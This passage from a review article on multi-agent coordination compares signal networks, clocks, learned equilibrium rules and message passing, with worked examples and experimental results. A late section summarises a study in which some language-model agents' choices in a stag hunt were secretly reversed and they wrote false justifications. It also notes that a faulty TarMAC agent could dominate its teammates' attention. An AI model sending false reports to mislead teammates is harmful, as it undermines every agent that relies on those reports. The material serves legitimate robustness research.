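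Agents can also learn to cope with unreliable signals. Lee and colleagues propose training them with missing or corrupted signals, and attaching each signal's age so that an agent can fall back on its own judgement when the signal is old. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) poses a more general problem, in which agents must act well whether they receive all, some or none of their teammates' observations, without knowing in advance how many they will receive. In *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on the reward a team loses when messages between agents are delayed. The limit depends on how far the information in late messages differs, over time, from what timely messages would have contained.

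The global state must also be collected before the coordinator can use it. In the landmark task, the central network returned only three numbers per step, one to each agent, but it first needed all 54 that the agents observed. Liu's coach avoids this step because the simulator supplies the state, and Lee and colleagues assume that an operator already collects it. They allow the coordinator's view to be delayed or compressed, but do not establish how much that would reduce the benefit.

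### Dependence on one component

A crash is the simpler kind of coordinator failure. The agents can keep the last signal, as in the lane game, or switch to policies they learned for acting alone. Engineers can also provide a replacement. *PANDA* (2026), an architecture for teams of software agents, can optionally save the central planner's plan and progress to another agent, so that a restarted planner can continue from there. In *SWARM+* (2026), which distributes computing jobs, each group of agents has several coordinators. When the researchers stopped one coordinator 60 seconds into a run, the average time to assign a job stayed at 0.81 seconds. Some jobs on their way to the stopped coordinator may not have finished before the test ended.

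Replacements for a signal network must send consistent signals. Liu's coach draws its strategies at random, so two copies with the same view of the state can choose different plans. If half the agents follow each copy, they may collide even though each plan is sound. The copies need the same random seed, or a rule that lets only one of them send signals at a time.

A coordinator that keeps running but sends bad signals is harder to deal with. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns of this in teams of language models with a central orchestrator. If the orchestrator divides a task badly, the error affects every agent below it, and those agents generally can't see enough of the whole task to notice. The same applies to any signal that tells agents what they cannot observe, since they have little to check it against. Backup copies of the coordinator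 do not help if they run the same network on the same faulty data. Lee and colleagues mostly assume a trustworthy coordinator and offer no guarantee against a corrupted one.

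## Simulations in which agents give meaning to an arbitrary signal

A clock can also coordinate agents, and it carries no data about the situation that could be faulty. But its values don't specify an action, so unless a designer assigns a meaning to each one, the agents have to settle the meanings among themselves. Researchers have simulated agents that do this by learning separately, each from its own results.

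### Sharing a radio channel

Cigler and Faltings designed a learning rule for $N$ identical agents that want to transmit over $C$ radio channels, where there are at least as many agents as channels. If two agents use the same channel in the same round, both transmissions fail. All the agents see the same signal, a random whole number from 0 to $K-1$. Each agent keeps a table that lists, for every signal value, either a channel to use or an instruction to stay silent. The rule works as follows:

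1. At the start, each agent fills every entry in its table with a random channel, so all of them try to transmit at every value.
2. When a value comes up, an agent with a channel listed for it transmits there. An agent listed as silent listens to one channel at random.
3. An agent whose transmission succeeds keeps its entry. After a collision, it changes the entry to "silent" with probability $p$ and otherwise keeps it.
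4. A listening agent that hears a free channel enters that channel in its table. If the channel is busy, it stays silent.

Once an agent has a channel to itself for a given signal value, no other agent disturbs it, because the others only move to channels they find free.

Take two agents, one channel and $p=1/2$. The first time a value appears, both transmit and collide. Half of the time exactly one of them then backs off, and the other owns that value from then on. A quarter of the time neither backs off, and they collide again at the value's next appearance. In the remaining quarter both back off, so the channel is silent next time. Both hear that it is free, and they start again. The expected number $T$ of wasted appearances therefore satisfies

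$$T=1+\tfrac14T+\tfrac14(1+T),\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=2.5.$$

On average, the agents go through two collisions and half a silent round to settle a value. They settle each value separately, so with ten values they waste an average of 25 rounds in total. Once all the values are settled, every round carries a successful transmission. The result is a correlated equilibrium because the owner of a value would lose by staying silent and the other agent would cause a collision by transmitting.

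### More signal values make the shares fairer

With only one signal value, the agent that wins the first contest keeps the channel for ever. With more values, each agent wins each of them with probability $C/N$, and the shares even out. Cigler and Faltings measure this with the *Jain index*, which is 1 when all agents have equal shares. After learning, it is

$$J=\frac{CK}{CK+N-C}.$$

For two agents and one channel this equals $K/(K+1)$, which is 0.5 with one value, 0.67 with two and 0.91 with ten. Large groups with few channels need many more values. To raise the index above 0.9, 64 agents need 10 values if they have 32 channels, but 568 if they have only one channel.

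More values also take longer to learn. Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected number of rounds is at most of the order of

$$(K\log K+2K)\,\frac{C}{1-p}\Bigl(C+\frac{\log N}{p}\Bigr).$$

Adding agents raises this bound only slightly because each collision silences a fraction $p$ of the contenders, however many there are. In simulations with 64 agents and 32 channels, learning time grew roughly in proportion to $K$. The agents can also improve fairness without extra values if those that already use many values back off more readily. With one version of this rule, the agents took about as long to learn as with the original.

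The agents don't need to know how many others there are. If a designer could number them and tell them the total, they could take turns by the clock and wouldn't need to learn. The rule assumes that agents cooperate. If failed transmissions carry no penalty, an agent that never backs off will end up with the channel to itself at every value of the signal.

Cigler and Faltings report that another team used the rule in a real wireless network, with the transmitted data packets as the signal. The network carried two to three times as much traffic as with random access.

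General-purpose learners may not learn to take turns. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that learned separately by Q-learning ended up further from perfect turn-taking than agents that acted at random. They won occasionally while exploring, then settled into poor habits as exploration faded. However, agents do not always need a signal to coordinate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes Q-learners that coordinated their use of a resource very well without one when their choices were moderately random and they valued both experience and future rewards. With too much randomness, they did worse than if they had tossed coins.

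### Fishing by the clock

Cigler and Faltings wrote their rule for a single task. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) gave ordinary reinforcement learning agents a clock and let them learn how to use it. Between 2 and 64 agents share a simulated fishery. At each step, each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is that effort multiplied by $s/(2S)$, where $s$ is the current stock and $S$ is the stock at which an unfished population settles. If $x$ fish remain after the catch, the next stock is $x\,e^{1-x/S}$. Each agent keeps its own catch, but a smaller stock reduces what every agent can catch.

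If all $N$ agents fish at full effort, they remove a fraction $N/(2S)$ of the stock at each step. A small stock then grows by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.72, so it survives only if

$$\Bigl(1-\frac{N}{2S}\Bigr)e>1,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad S>0.79N.$$

Danassis and colleagues describe each fishery by a multiplier $M$, the ratio of $S$ to this threshold. When $M$ is below about 0.63, agents wipe out the fish in one step if they all fish at full effort.

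Each agent trains its own neural network to increase its own catch. The network receives the agent's last effort, its last catch and the clock, but no direct information about the stock or the other agents. The clock is a list of zeros with a single 1, which moves one place at every step and starts from a random place in each episode. In most tests, the list has one place per agent. The comparison agents get a one-place list that always holds a 1 and so gives no information. An episode lasts 500 steps unless the stock collapses, and training lasts up to 5,000 episodes.

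Danassis and colleagues tested 48 scarce settings, with six group sizes and multipliers from 0.2 to 0.9. Fishing lasted at least 475 steps on average in 25 of these settings with the clock and in 18 without it. The clock mattered most in large groups. With 32 or 64 agents, fishing lasted that long in four of the 16 scarce settings with the clock and in none without it. The table gives examples, averaged over eight training runs.

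| Agents | $M$ | Steps, no clock | Steps, clock | Total catch, no clock | Total catch, clock | Catch at best constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 11 | 491 | 5 | 160 | 420 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 240 | 496 | 70 | 154 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 0.7 | 71 | 500 | 34 | 197 | 2,900 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 53 | 500 | 101 | 1,517 | 7,500 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 500 | 500 | 297 | 5,351 | 8,400 |
| 64 | 1.2 | 500 | 500 | 8,368 | 9,901 | 10,000 |

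Danassis and colleagues report that the clock raised the total catch by 258% on average. A few huge gains, such as the 34-fold increase in the first row, account for much of this average. In some settings the clock made little difference, and two agents at $M=0.5$ caught 9% less with it.

The last column follows from the model's equations. If every agent always fishes at an effort of about $0.68M$, the stock settles at a level where they can catch 43% of it at every step indefinitely. This plan needs no clock, and when fish were scarce, agents following it would have caught several times as much as the trained agents did with a clock. The clock therefore helped the agents find better behaviour, but it was not necessary for a good total catch. Constant effort might not last among selfish agents, since each could catch more by fishing harder. Taking turns might not last either, as Danassis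 and colleagues do not report whether an agent could gain by retraining while the others kept to their turns.

Some groups learned to take turns. In one run with four agents, two fished at the first and third clock values and the other two at the second and fourth. Without the clock, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. In another run, two agents with three clock values alternated on two of them and both rested on the third, which let the stock recover. Turn-taking does not explain every gain. At $M=1$, 64 agents without a clock all fished at close to full effort. With the clock, about 56 still did so at any one time, but this small restraint raised the total catch 18-fold.

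To measure how much an agent used the clock, Danassis and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the clock value and the agent's effort. They gave the trained network 100 random inputs, combined each with every clock value, and sampled 100 actions for each combination. The estimate is high if the effort changes with the clock. For eight agents, it was 1.01 at $M=0.4$, where the fish stock collapsed without the clock and survived with it, but only 0.10 at $M=1.2$. It was about 0.04 when the fish ran out almost at once.

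A longer clock helped too. For 32 agents in three scarce settings, the average gain in catch rose from 263% with 16 clock values to 474% with 48. Knowing the group's exact size was therefore unnecessary. But none of these tests gave each agent a private clock with its own random starting point, so they do not show whether the agents need a common clock.

The results above come from agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can change a policy. Agents trained with another algorithm, DDPG, did not learn to fish sustainably in any setting, with or without the clock.

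### Searching for the best equilibrium

The fishing agents had no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. Theorists have found simple rules that lead separate learners towards correlated equilibria, and *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) reports that some work efficiently in every finite game. These rules usually work by reducing *regret*, the extra payoff a player would have had from acting differently in the past. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that rules which compare past play only with a single fixed action guarantee a coarse correlated equilibrium. To reach a correlated equilibrium, a rule must also reduce *swap regret*, the extra payoff a player would have had from replacing each action with a better alternative, considered separately for each action.

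Neither guarantee concerns which equilibrium the players reach. Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, designed a rule that looks for the best one. In symbols, a joint distribution $q$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every fixed action $b_i$,

$$\sum_a q(a)\,u_i(a)\;\ge\;\sum_a q(a)\,u_i(b_i,a_{-i}).$$

It is *efficient* if no other coarse correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff.

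In every round, all the agents see the same random number between 0 and 1. A strategy divides this range into equal parts and assigns an action to each. Every agent has a current strategy and is in one of two modes, which Borowski and colleagues call content and discontent. The agents learn over long periods, each with three phases. They first play their current strategies and record their average payoffs. In the second phase, a content agent nearly always keeps playing its current strategy but occasionally tries a single fixed action, while a discontent agent tries a random strategy. In the third phase, a content agent keeps its experiment only if it gave a clearly higher payoff, and all the agents measure their payoffs again. A content agent that has not experimented becomes discontent if its payoff has fallen.

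A discontent agent becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, where $u$ is its average payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. For two discontent agents, the probability that both settle at once is

$$\varepsilon^{1-u_1}\,\varepsilon^{1-u_2}=\varepsilon^{2-(u_1+u_2)},$$

which depends on their total payoff. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is 16% if each gets 0.8 and 1% if each gets 0.5. The occasional trials of a fixed action break up arrangements that are not coarse correlated equilibria. Borowski and colleagues prove that, as $\varepsilon$ becomes small, the agents spend almost all their time at the best coarse correlated equilibrium that their strategies can express.

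In the simulations, two agents used the rule to play a game with three actions each. The game's efficient coarse correlated equilibrium alternates at random between two outcomes, which give 0.85 to one player and 0.75 to the other. The agents played this equilibrium for 9% of the second half of the simulation when $\varepsilon$ was 0.15, and for 87% when it was 0.01. The equilibrium holds only if the players commit in advance, because a player who sees that the signal gives them the smaller payoff could get 1 by switching to another action. The rule never exposes this weakness because content agents experiment with one action for all signals, not just some of them.

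For two agents, the proof also requires each phase to last more than $1/\varepsilon^5$ rounds, which is over 10 billion when $\varepsilon=0.01$. The simulations used much shorter phases, and Borowski and colleagues did not try smaller values of $\varepsilon$ because learning slows sharply as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

### Exploring at the same time

Learners can also miss a good equilibrium because they experiment at different times. In *Emergent Correlated Equilibrium through Synchronized Exploration* (2020), Beliaev, Wang and colleagues trained two agents on the game of chicken with the payoffs used earlier. The best device for that game sent its private suggestions as numbers, 0 for "yield" and 1 for "dare", and the agents had to learn what the numbers meant.

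Suppose two agents have settled into a habit where one always dares and the other always yields. The daring agent's payoff falls from 7 to 6 if it alone switches to yielding, and the yielding agent's falls from 2 to 0 if it alone switches to daring. Each therefore learns to keep the habit when it explores alone. Agents usually explore by acting at random in a small share of rounds, which are chosen independently for each agent. If that share is 10%, both explore together in only 1% of rounds. Beliaev and colleagues made them explore in the same rounds, which raises the figure to 10%.

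With this change, agents trained by deep Q-learning reached the correlated equilibrium. The same agents with independent exploration, and agents trained by two other standard methods, settled on one-sided Nash equilibria. Agents trained by a fourth method, LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how the other learns, earned more than all of these but did not settle at any equilibrium. Synchronised exploration itself depends on a common signal, since both agents need to know when to experiment.

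In a harder game, two children on a small grid had to reach their grandmother's house before they could decide who would eat the cookies. The payoffs were designed so that the ideal use of the signal was the same as in chicken. No method reached the correlated equilibrium, and the signal had no effect on the agents' estimates of the value of their actions. Beliaev and colleagues note that the agents were not directly rewarded for responding to the signal, whereas mutual-information terms provide such a reward in centrally trained teams. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) takes a related approach by rewarding agents for exploring jointly, but it also trains them centrally, with a critic that uses every agent's information.

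### Training networks to obey

Changing the training objective can make agents respond to a signal. In the University of Warwick student paper *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, Sampat (2026) trained pairs of neural networks on a stream of randomly generated games with two actions per player. Each network received both players' payoffs and a private recommendation from a mediator.

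At first, Sampat trained each network to reduce its ordinary regret, the gap between its payoff and that of its best single action against the other network. The networks learned to choose the same action whatever the mediator recommended. They could meet this objective without using the recommendations, because regret is zero at any Nash equilibrium, including those in which both players ignore the mediator. Making the recommendation a larger part of the input did not help, nor did an architecture that forced the network to combine it with the payoffs. Training first on games in which following the recommendations gave both players higher payoffs than any Nash equilibrium raised the success rate from 0% to 43%.

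Sampat then replaced the objective with one based on swap regret. If the mediator recommends action $r$ and the other network is expected to play $\hat\sigma$, the new loss is

$$\Bigl(\max_{a'}\,\max\bigl\{0,\;u_i(a',\hat\sigma)-u_i(r,\hat\sigma)\bigr\}\Bigr)^2.$$

The loss is positive whenever another action would give a higher payoff than the recommended one. With this loss, the networks followed the mediator in 79% of unseen games on average, with results between 68% and 90% across 100 tests. Sampat counted a game as a success if both networks' choices depended on the recommendation and the recommended action was always the most likely one.

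The loss was zero by the first check, 9,000 steps into a run of 900,000, yet about a fifth of the test games still failed. This may be because the loss formula includes the other network's action probabilities but not the network's own, so it measures whether a network would gain by obeying the mediator, not whether it obeys. Suppose two players each get 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If the mediator recommends A, choosing A is the better reply if the other player chooses A more than a quarter of the time. The loss can therefore be zero even if both networks respond to that recommendation by choosing B 70% of the time.

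The setting also made obedience easier than it would be for agents that learn only from experience. Training each network with this loss requires using the other's policy. In Sampat's description, the mediator recommends the pair of actions with the highest total payoff, which both networks could have worked out from their inputs. The experiment is better evidence that a training objective can produce obedience than that separate learners would discover the value of a mediator.

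### Learning time, fairness and shared history

A convention that agents have learned exists only in their tables or networks. A newcomer can read the same clock as everyone else, but it has no record of what the others do at each value. Cigler and Faltings simulated this with one channel, starting with a quarter of the agents and adding the rest one at a time, each after the others had settled. When newcomers tried to transmit at every value, the last quarter to join ended up using the channel about 4.5 times as much as the first quarter. When newcomers instead tried only their fair share of the values, they used it about a fifth as much as the first quarter. A newcomer collides at every value it tries, while each established agent collides at only a few, so the newcomer backs off more often.

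Agents that lose their memory cause more disruption when the signal has many values. In simulations with 32 agents and one channel, Cigler and Faltings gave each agent a small chance of restarting in every round. With 160 signal values, a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 was enough to reduce the share of successful rounds to about 37%, the same as random access. At that rate, one of the agents restarts about every 300 rounds, and each value comes up only about twice in that time. With 32 values, the group could withstand about ten times as many restarts before performance fell as far. So the extra values make the shares fairer but also lengthen the time the agents need to repair their convention.

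Occasional misreadings do less damage than restarts, because an agent that misreads the signal still has its table. The groups of 32 performed well until each agent misread the signal about 10% of the time. Their performance dropped sooner, at an error rate of about 1%, when the errors were in reports of whether a transmission had succeeded or a channel was free. Such errors can make agents rewrite correct entries in their tables.

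## Signals compared with messages between agents

Agents with a channel between them can share their observations directly, whereas a clock or a random number carries no information about what they have observed. Since 2016, researchers have trained neural networks that learn what to send. Message passing is the main alternative to a signal network in teams whose members see different things.

### How learned messages work

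Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced an early design called CommNet. Each agent's network first turns its observation into a list of numbers, $h_j$. With $J$ agents, agent $j$ then receives the average of the others' lists,

$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{i\ne j}h_i,$$

and computes a new $h_j$ from its old one and $c_j$. After a fixed number of such rounds, the network turns $h_j$ into probabilities for the agent's actions. Nobody specifies what the numbers mean. Every step before the final choice of action is differentiable, so training can adjust what one agent sends according to how it changes another agent's action.

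Averaging messages can destroy information. If one teammate sends +1 in some position and another sends −1, the receiver gets 0, just as if both had sent nothing.

Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, replaced the plain average with attention. Each message has two parts, a signature $k_i$ of 16 numbers that describes whom it is for, and a value $v_i$ of 32 numbers with the content. Each receiver produces a query $q_j$ that describes what it needs. The receiver weights each message by how well the signature matches the query:

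$$\alpha_{ji}=\frac{\exp(q_j\cdot k_i/4)}{\sum_m\exp(q_j\cdot k_m/4)},\qquad c_j=\sum_i\alpha_{ji}v_i.$$

The products $q_j\cdot k_i$ are divided by 4, the square root of the signature's length, and a softmax turns the results into weights. If there are two messages and their products are 8 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.12. In one test, four agents searched a picture for shapes of assigned colours, and each could see only a small patch. When one agent moved past a blue shape, the agent looking for blue began to give weight to that agent's messages and later reached the shape.

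More recent designs let agents choose their recipients more actively. In *T2MAC* (2024), an agent writes a different message for each recipient and decides when to send it. In the paper's tests, T2MAC's way of combining messages worked better than CommNet's summing or TarMAC's attention. The older designs are still standard reference points. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, a taxonomy from November 2026, illustrates targeted communication with TarMAC and another method from 2018, in which agents form temporary groups to exchange messages.

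### What reaches an agent, and at what cost

| | Signal network | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Information an agent can receive | Anything in the global state | Anything a teammate has observed |
| One-way links for $N$ agents | $N$, plus any needed to collect the state | Up to $N(N-1)$ |
| Delay | One trip, plus the time to collect the state | One trip for each round of messages |
| What training must produce | One sender and $N$ listeners | $N$ agents that both send and listen |
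| Effect of a failed part | Every agent loses its signal | Teammates lose one agent's information |

Messages and signals can each carry information that the other cannot. Messages can share private bits that the global state omits, while a signal can convey information that no agent observes, such as the changing schedule in the longer version of the lane game. Lee and colleagues did not test message passing in either version. It would solve the one-shot game, because each agent could broadcast a random number and take the lane that matches its number's rank. In the longer game, it would work only if rewards gave useful feedback, because the agents otherwise have no information about the schedule to share.

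If every agent writes to every other, ten agents need 90 one-way links and a hundred need 9,900, whereas a coordinator needs one per agent. On a shared radio channel, a hundred agents would need only a hundred broadcasts, but each agent would still have to process 99 messages. At TarMAC's message size, that is 4,752 numbers per step, compared with 64 in a Taobao signal. TarMAC's attention does not reduce this traffic, because agents receive every message before selecting among them. Sending messages only to neighbours does reduce it, but information from more distant agents then takes several rounds to arrive. TarMAC's messages also arrive one step late, so agents act on what their teammates observed in the previous step.

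Messages may also be harder to learn. In *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, another version of their paper on competing teams, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019) divide communication into three tasks: sending something meaningful, picking it out from everything else on the channel, and interpreting it. They argue that with a common signal, agents only have to learn the interpreting. This is true of their random signal, which comes from a fixed distribution. But a state-dependent signal network still has to learn what to send, and in the HAMMER experiments, a central network that learned only from the agents' rewards did this badly.

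Lee and colleagues make three objections to messages between peers. First, when a team fails, it is hard to determine during training whether bad actions or bad messages were the cause. Second, a learned code may stop working when a new agent joins. Third, large teams have too many messages if every pair of agents communicates. The first two objections also apply to a signal network trained together with its agents. Their two-stage training reduces the first problem by fixing the agents' responses before the coordinator learns. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues test these arguments against a message-passing system.

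### When messages are free

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, prove that when messages are free, a team can do no better than to have every agent share every observation. Agents who know all the observations can work out which messages any other method would have produced, and act as they would have after receiving those messages.

When agents can share all their observations without penalty, the team faces the same problem as a single decision-maker with everyone's observations, which makes planning much easier. Without communication, or when messages carry a penalty, finding the best plan for two or more agents is NEXP-complete, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Penalty-free communication makes it PSPACE-complete, the same as planning for one agent with partial information. If the combined observations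 reveal the true state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Even then, planning can be slow for a large team, because the problem description lists every combination of the agents' actions.

Once every agent has all the observations, a signal computed from those observations adds nothing. Conversely, a hub with all the observations could send each agent its part of the best joint action. Free messages and a fully informed hub therefore allow the same best payoff, and the choice between them depends on cost, delay and reliability. The theorem assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors.

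Real messages use bandwidth and energy, and may reveal information to competitors. In the game of private bits, exchanging the bits raises the expected score from 1/2 to 1, so it is worthwhile only if the messages themselves reduce the score by less than half a point. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, study teams whose combined observations reveal the state. They prove that if every message reduces the team's reward by the same amount, the agents need no messages other than their own latest observations. This no longer holds if shorter messages reduce the reward by less. Two robots trying to meet on a grid might then do better to send one coordinate instead of two, or their distance from a known landmark.

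Deciding when a message is worth sending is in general as hard as planning without communication, so engineers use rules of thumb. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM, one system that uses them, tended to send unnecessary messages in a wide range of tasks.

### Hubs that collect observations

CommNet can run without any direct links between agents. Let $H$ be the sum of all the agents' lists. A hub could collect the lists and broadcast $H$, and each agent could then find its own average,

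$$c_j=\frac{H-h_j}{J-1}.$$

The agents would act the same way if they instead sent reports to a centre and received a common signal in return. TarMAC could also use a centre, but it would need a separate signal for each agent because every receiver weights the messages differently. Sukhbaatar and colleagues note that, in a fully cooperative team, separate controllers that exchange messages are equivalent to parts of one large network.

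A hub is a form of message passing if agents have to send it their observations as they act, as they do in HAMMER, so a fair count of its bandwidth includes those reports. Amazon's neural coordinator instead uses records that the retailer already keeps, so its signals are the only added communication.

Lee and colleagues instead distinguish a coordinator's signals from messages by their content. In their view, messages contain local information from which each agent works out what it needs, while a coordinator sends assignments that already fit together. They accept that a messaging system is a coordinator if its central module issues such assignments. This test is hard to apply to learned systems, where a list of numbers may mix observations with instructions, and it is easier to check who has to send what.

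### What experiments have compared

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test that gives a signal network and message-passing agents the same observations and bandwidth. In the Taobao test, the message-passing baselines scored below the signal network, but the test re-ranked old clicks, so it could not measure coordination.

In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' first test, messages helped agents who only needed to divide up roles. In each round, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each pull one of five levers, and the reward is the share of the five levers that at least one agent pulls. Each agent knows only its own number. Their messaging model, CommNet, scored 0.94 when trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 0.59 for agents without messages. It scored 0.99 when trained instead on correct answers, which the researchers found by ranking the agents' numbers. The score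 without messages was a weak baseline, because agents who pull levers at random would average $1-(4/5)^5$, or about 0.67. The five agents would score 1 without any messages between them if a dispenser dealt each a different lever number.

Their second test comes closer to comparing messages with central control. Up to ten cars cross a junction on a grid, and each sees only the cells around it. A run of 40 steps fails if any cars collide. One baseline is a single central network that takes in every car's observation and chooses all the actions. The table gives the percentage of failed runs for three types of network, with standard deviations over five training runs.

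| Network type | CommNet | No messages | One central network | Messages made of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 2.2 ± 0.6 | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |
| Recurrent | 7.6 ± 1.4 | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 19.7 | 15.2 ± 2.1 |
| LSTM | 1.6 ± 1.0 | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 3.4 |

CommNet failed least often with every type. The central network had the same information and could in principle have represented the same behaviour, so the difference must come from learning. Because CommNet uses the same weights for every car, what one car learns applies to all of them, whereas the central network has to learn it separately for each. A signal network could share weights in the same way. The central network also controlled the cars directly instead of sending signals to separate agents, so the result does not show that messages are better than signals.

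The benefit of messages depended on the task. Cars using CommNet avoided collisions in 90% of runs even when they could not see the surrounding cells. On a harder map with four connected junctions, agents using CommNet failed in 22.5% of runs and agents without messages failed in 26.9%, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. Messages made of symbols did not help on this map, where agents using them failed in 28.2% of runs.

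### Choosing an equilibrium with single bits

Messages can also help agents settle on a convention while they learn. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, designed a scheme in which agents with different interests look for the equilibrium with the highest total welfare. Every agent observes the global state and its own rewards, but not the others' actions or rewards. Learning takes place in phases:

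1. Each agent picks a random strategy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and follows it for a few hundred steps.
2. It estimates its payoff $U_i$ and the best payoff it could have had against the others' strategies.
3. If the shortfall is within its tolerance, it broadcasts a 1, for "content", with probability $\xi^{\,C_i-U_i}$. Otherwise it broadcasts a 0. Here $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $C_i$ is at least as high as any payoff the agent can get.
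4. If all the bits are 1, each agent adds a point to the strategy it has just used.

After many phases, each agent commits to its strategy with the most points. The agents send their bits independently, so their probabilities multiply and the payoffs add up in the exponent:

$$P(\text{all content})=\xi^{\,\sum_i C_i-\sum_i U_i}.$$

If $\xi=0.1$ and payoffs cannot exceed 1, a pair of strategies that gives two agents 0.9 and 0.7 gets unanimous approval 40% of the time, compared with 25% for a pair that gives them 1 and 0.4. The first agent prefers the pair that gives it 1, but the other pair collects more points. The scheme uses the same principle as Borowski and colleagues' rule for discontent agents, except that each agent now broadcasts its mood to the others.

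Each agent counts points only for its own strategies, so many mediocre combinations could together outweigh the best one. The proof avoids this by requiring a small $\xi$. If there are 100 acceptable combinations and the best leads by 0.5, $\xi$ must be below about 1 in 10,000. Approval then becomes rare, and the better pair in the example would get it only 2.5% of the time. Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the expected loss relative to the best equilibrium grows with the logarithm of time, plus a term proportional to time multiplied by the rate of random exploration within phases.

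In tests on games with three agents, three states and three actions, the scheme came close to the best welfare. Each test ran for a million phases of 200 or 250 steps. The reported communication is 12 bits per phase, but that is the figure for four agents with a link between every pair. Three agents would need six bits.

Each agent broadcasts only one bit per phase, but the total can be larger than if the agents shared their payoffs directly. These games have only 19,683 combinations of strategies. Agents willing to reveal their payoffs could try each combination once, with each agent reporting a 32-bit payoff and one bit for whether it was satisfied. If one phase is enough to measure a payoff, as the proof assumes, this would take about 1.9 million bits. In the tests, the three agents broadcast 3 million bits and took about 50 times as many phases as trying each combination once would. The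 single-bit scheme is more useful when agents want to keep their payoffs private or can send only very short messages.

The scheme looks for fixed plans, so it cannot find the correlated equilibria that a private signal makes possible. In the game of chicken, the fixed equilibria give a total of 9, while the best correlated equilibrium gives 10.5. But agents willing to give up one point would also accept a plan in which both yield, for a total of 12. The scheme therefore depends on how much the agents are willing to sacrifice and on their honesty. An agent can gain influence by using a smaller $\xi$ than the others, because this makes the agent harder to satisfy. An agent whose transmitter is stuck on 0 would prevent any strategy from getting a point.

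### Corrupted messages among language models

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when language models cannot rely on one another's reports. The agents in each group ran the same model and played a stag hunt. In the main setting, five agents chose Stag or Hare. Hare always earned 2, while Stag earned 4 if at least three agents chose it and 0 otherwise. The agents reported their choices in a fixed order, and each read the earlier reports before choosing. For some agents, the program secretly reversed both the reported choice and the action that counted, and had the model write a justification for the reversed choice. The others did not know this could happen.

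As the share of corrupted agents rose from 20% to 80%, the success rate fell from 97.2% to 12.3%. Most of this drop comes directly from reversing the corrupted agents' choices. If all five agents choose Stag, reversing two choices leaves three, which is enough to succeed, but reversing three leaves only two. Based on the agents' original choices, the success rate would have fallen only to 77.8%.

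The honest agents still earned less than the 2 per turn they would have earned by ignoring every report and choosing Hare. They averaged 1.70 with three of five agents corrupted and 1.44 with four corrupted. An honest agent that had seen only Stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag than one that had seen none. This is a correlation, and the experiment cannot isolate the harm done by false messages because it changed the reports and the actions together. A cleaner test would reverse only the reports. The experiment also had no matching condition with five uncorrupted agents.

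### Is a signal network safer?

A signal network removes the risk of false reports from teammates only if it does not depend on those reports. If the agents supply its input, a corrupted agent can give it false data, which the network can then pass on to every agent. If the network has its own sensors or records, those become the weak point. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinator's channel is "no more inherently secure" than messages between agents.

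The number of independent sources matters more than whether information passes between agents or through a coordinator. Suppose five agents each observe which side a prize is on, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If they exchange reports and follow the majority, they are wrong less than 1% of the time. A coordinator with a single sensor of the same quality would mislead all five 10% of the time. But a coordinator that received the five reports could take the same majority vote, adding only the risk of its own failure. If each agent instead holds a different piece of the answer and the team needs all five, voting can't correct errors. At least one piece is then wrong 41% of the time, whether the agents exchange the pieces directly or send them to a coordinator.

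Learned messages do not provide this protection automatically. In TarMAC, a faulty agent could dominate what its teammates receive by sending a signature with very large numbers that match their queries. Limiting the size of these numbers would reduce the problem, but false content in an ordinary-looking message would still get through.

A team can use both signals and messages. Lee and colleagues suggest that neighbours could use messages to make fast local adjustments and to supply data to a coordinator, which would send assignments less often. Robots could also use these messages to check the coordinator's instructions. For example, two robots told to enter the same narrow corridor could compare instructions and stop before they met.

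## Experiments with people and language models

People and language models can understand a signal and still ignore it. Economists have tested how often people follow private recommendations in simple games played for money. Researchers have begun to run similar games with language models, mostly without a signal.

### Doubt about the other player

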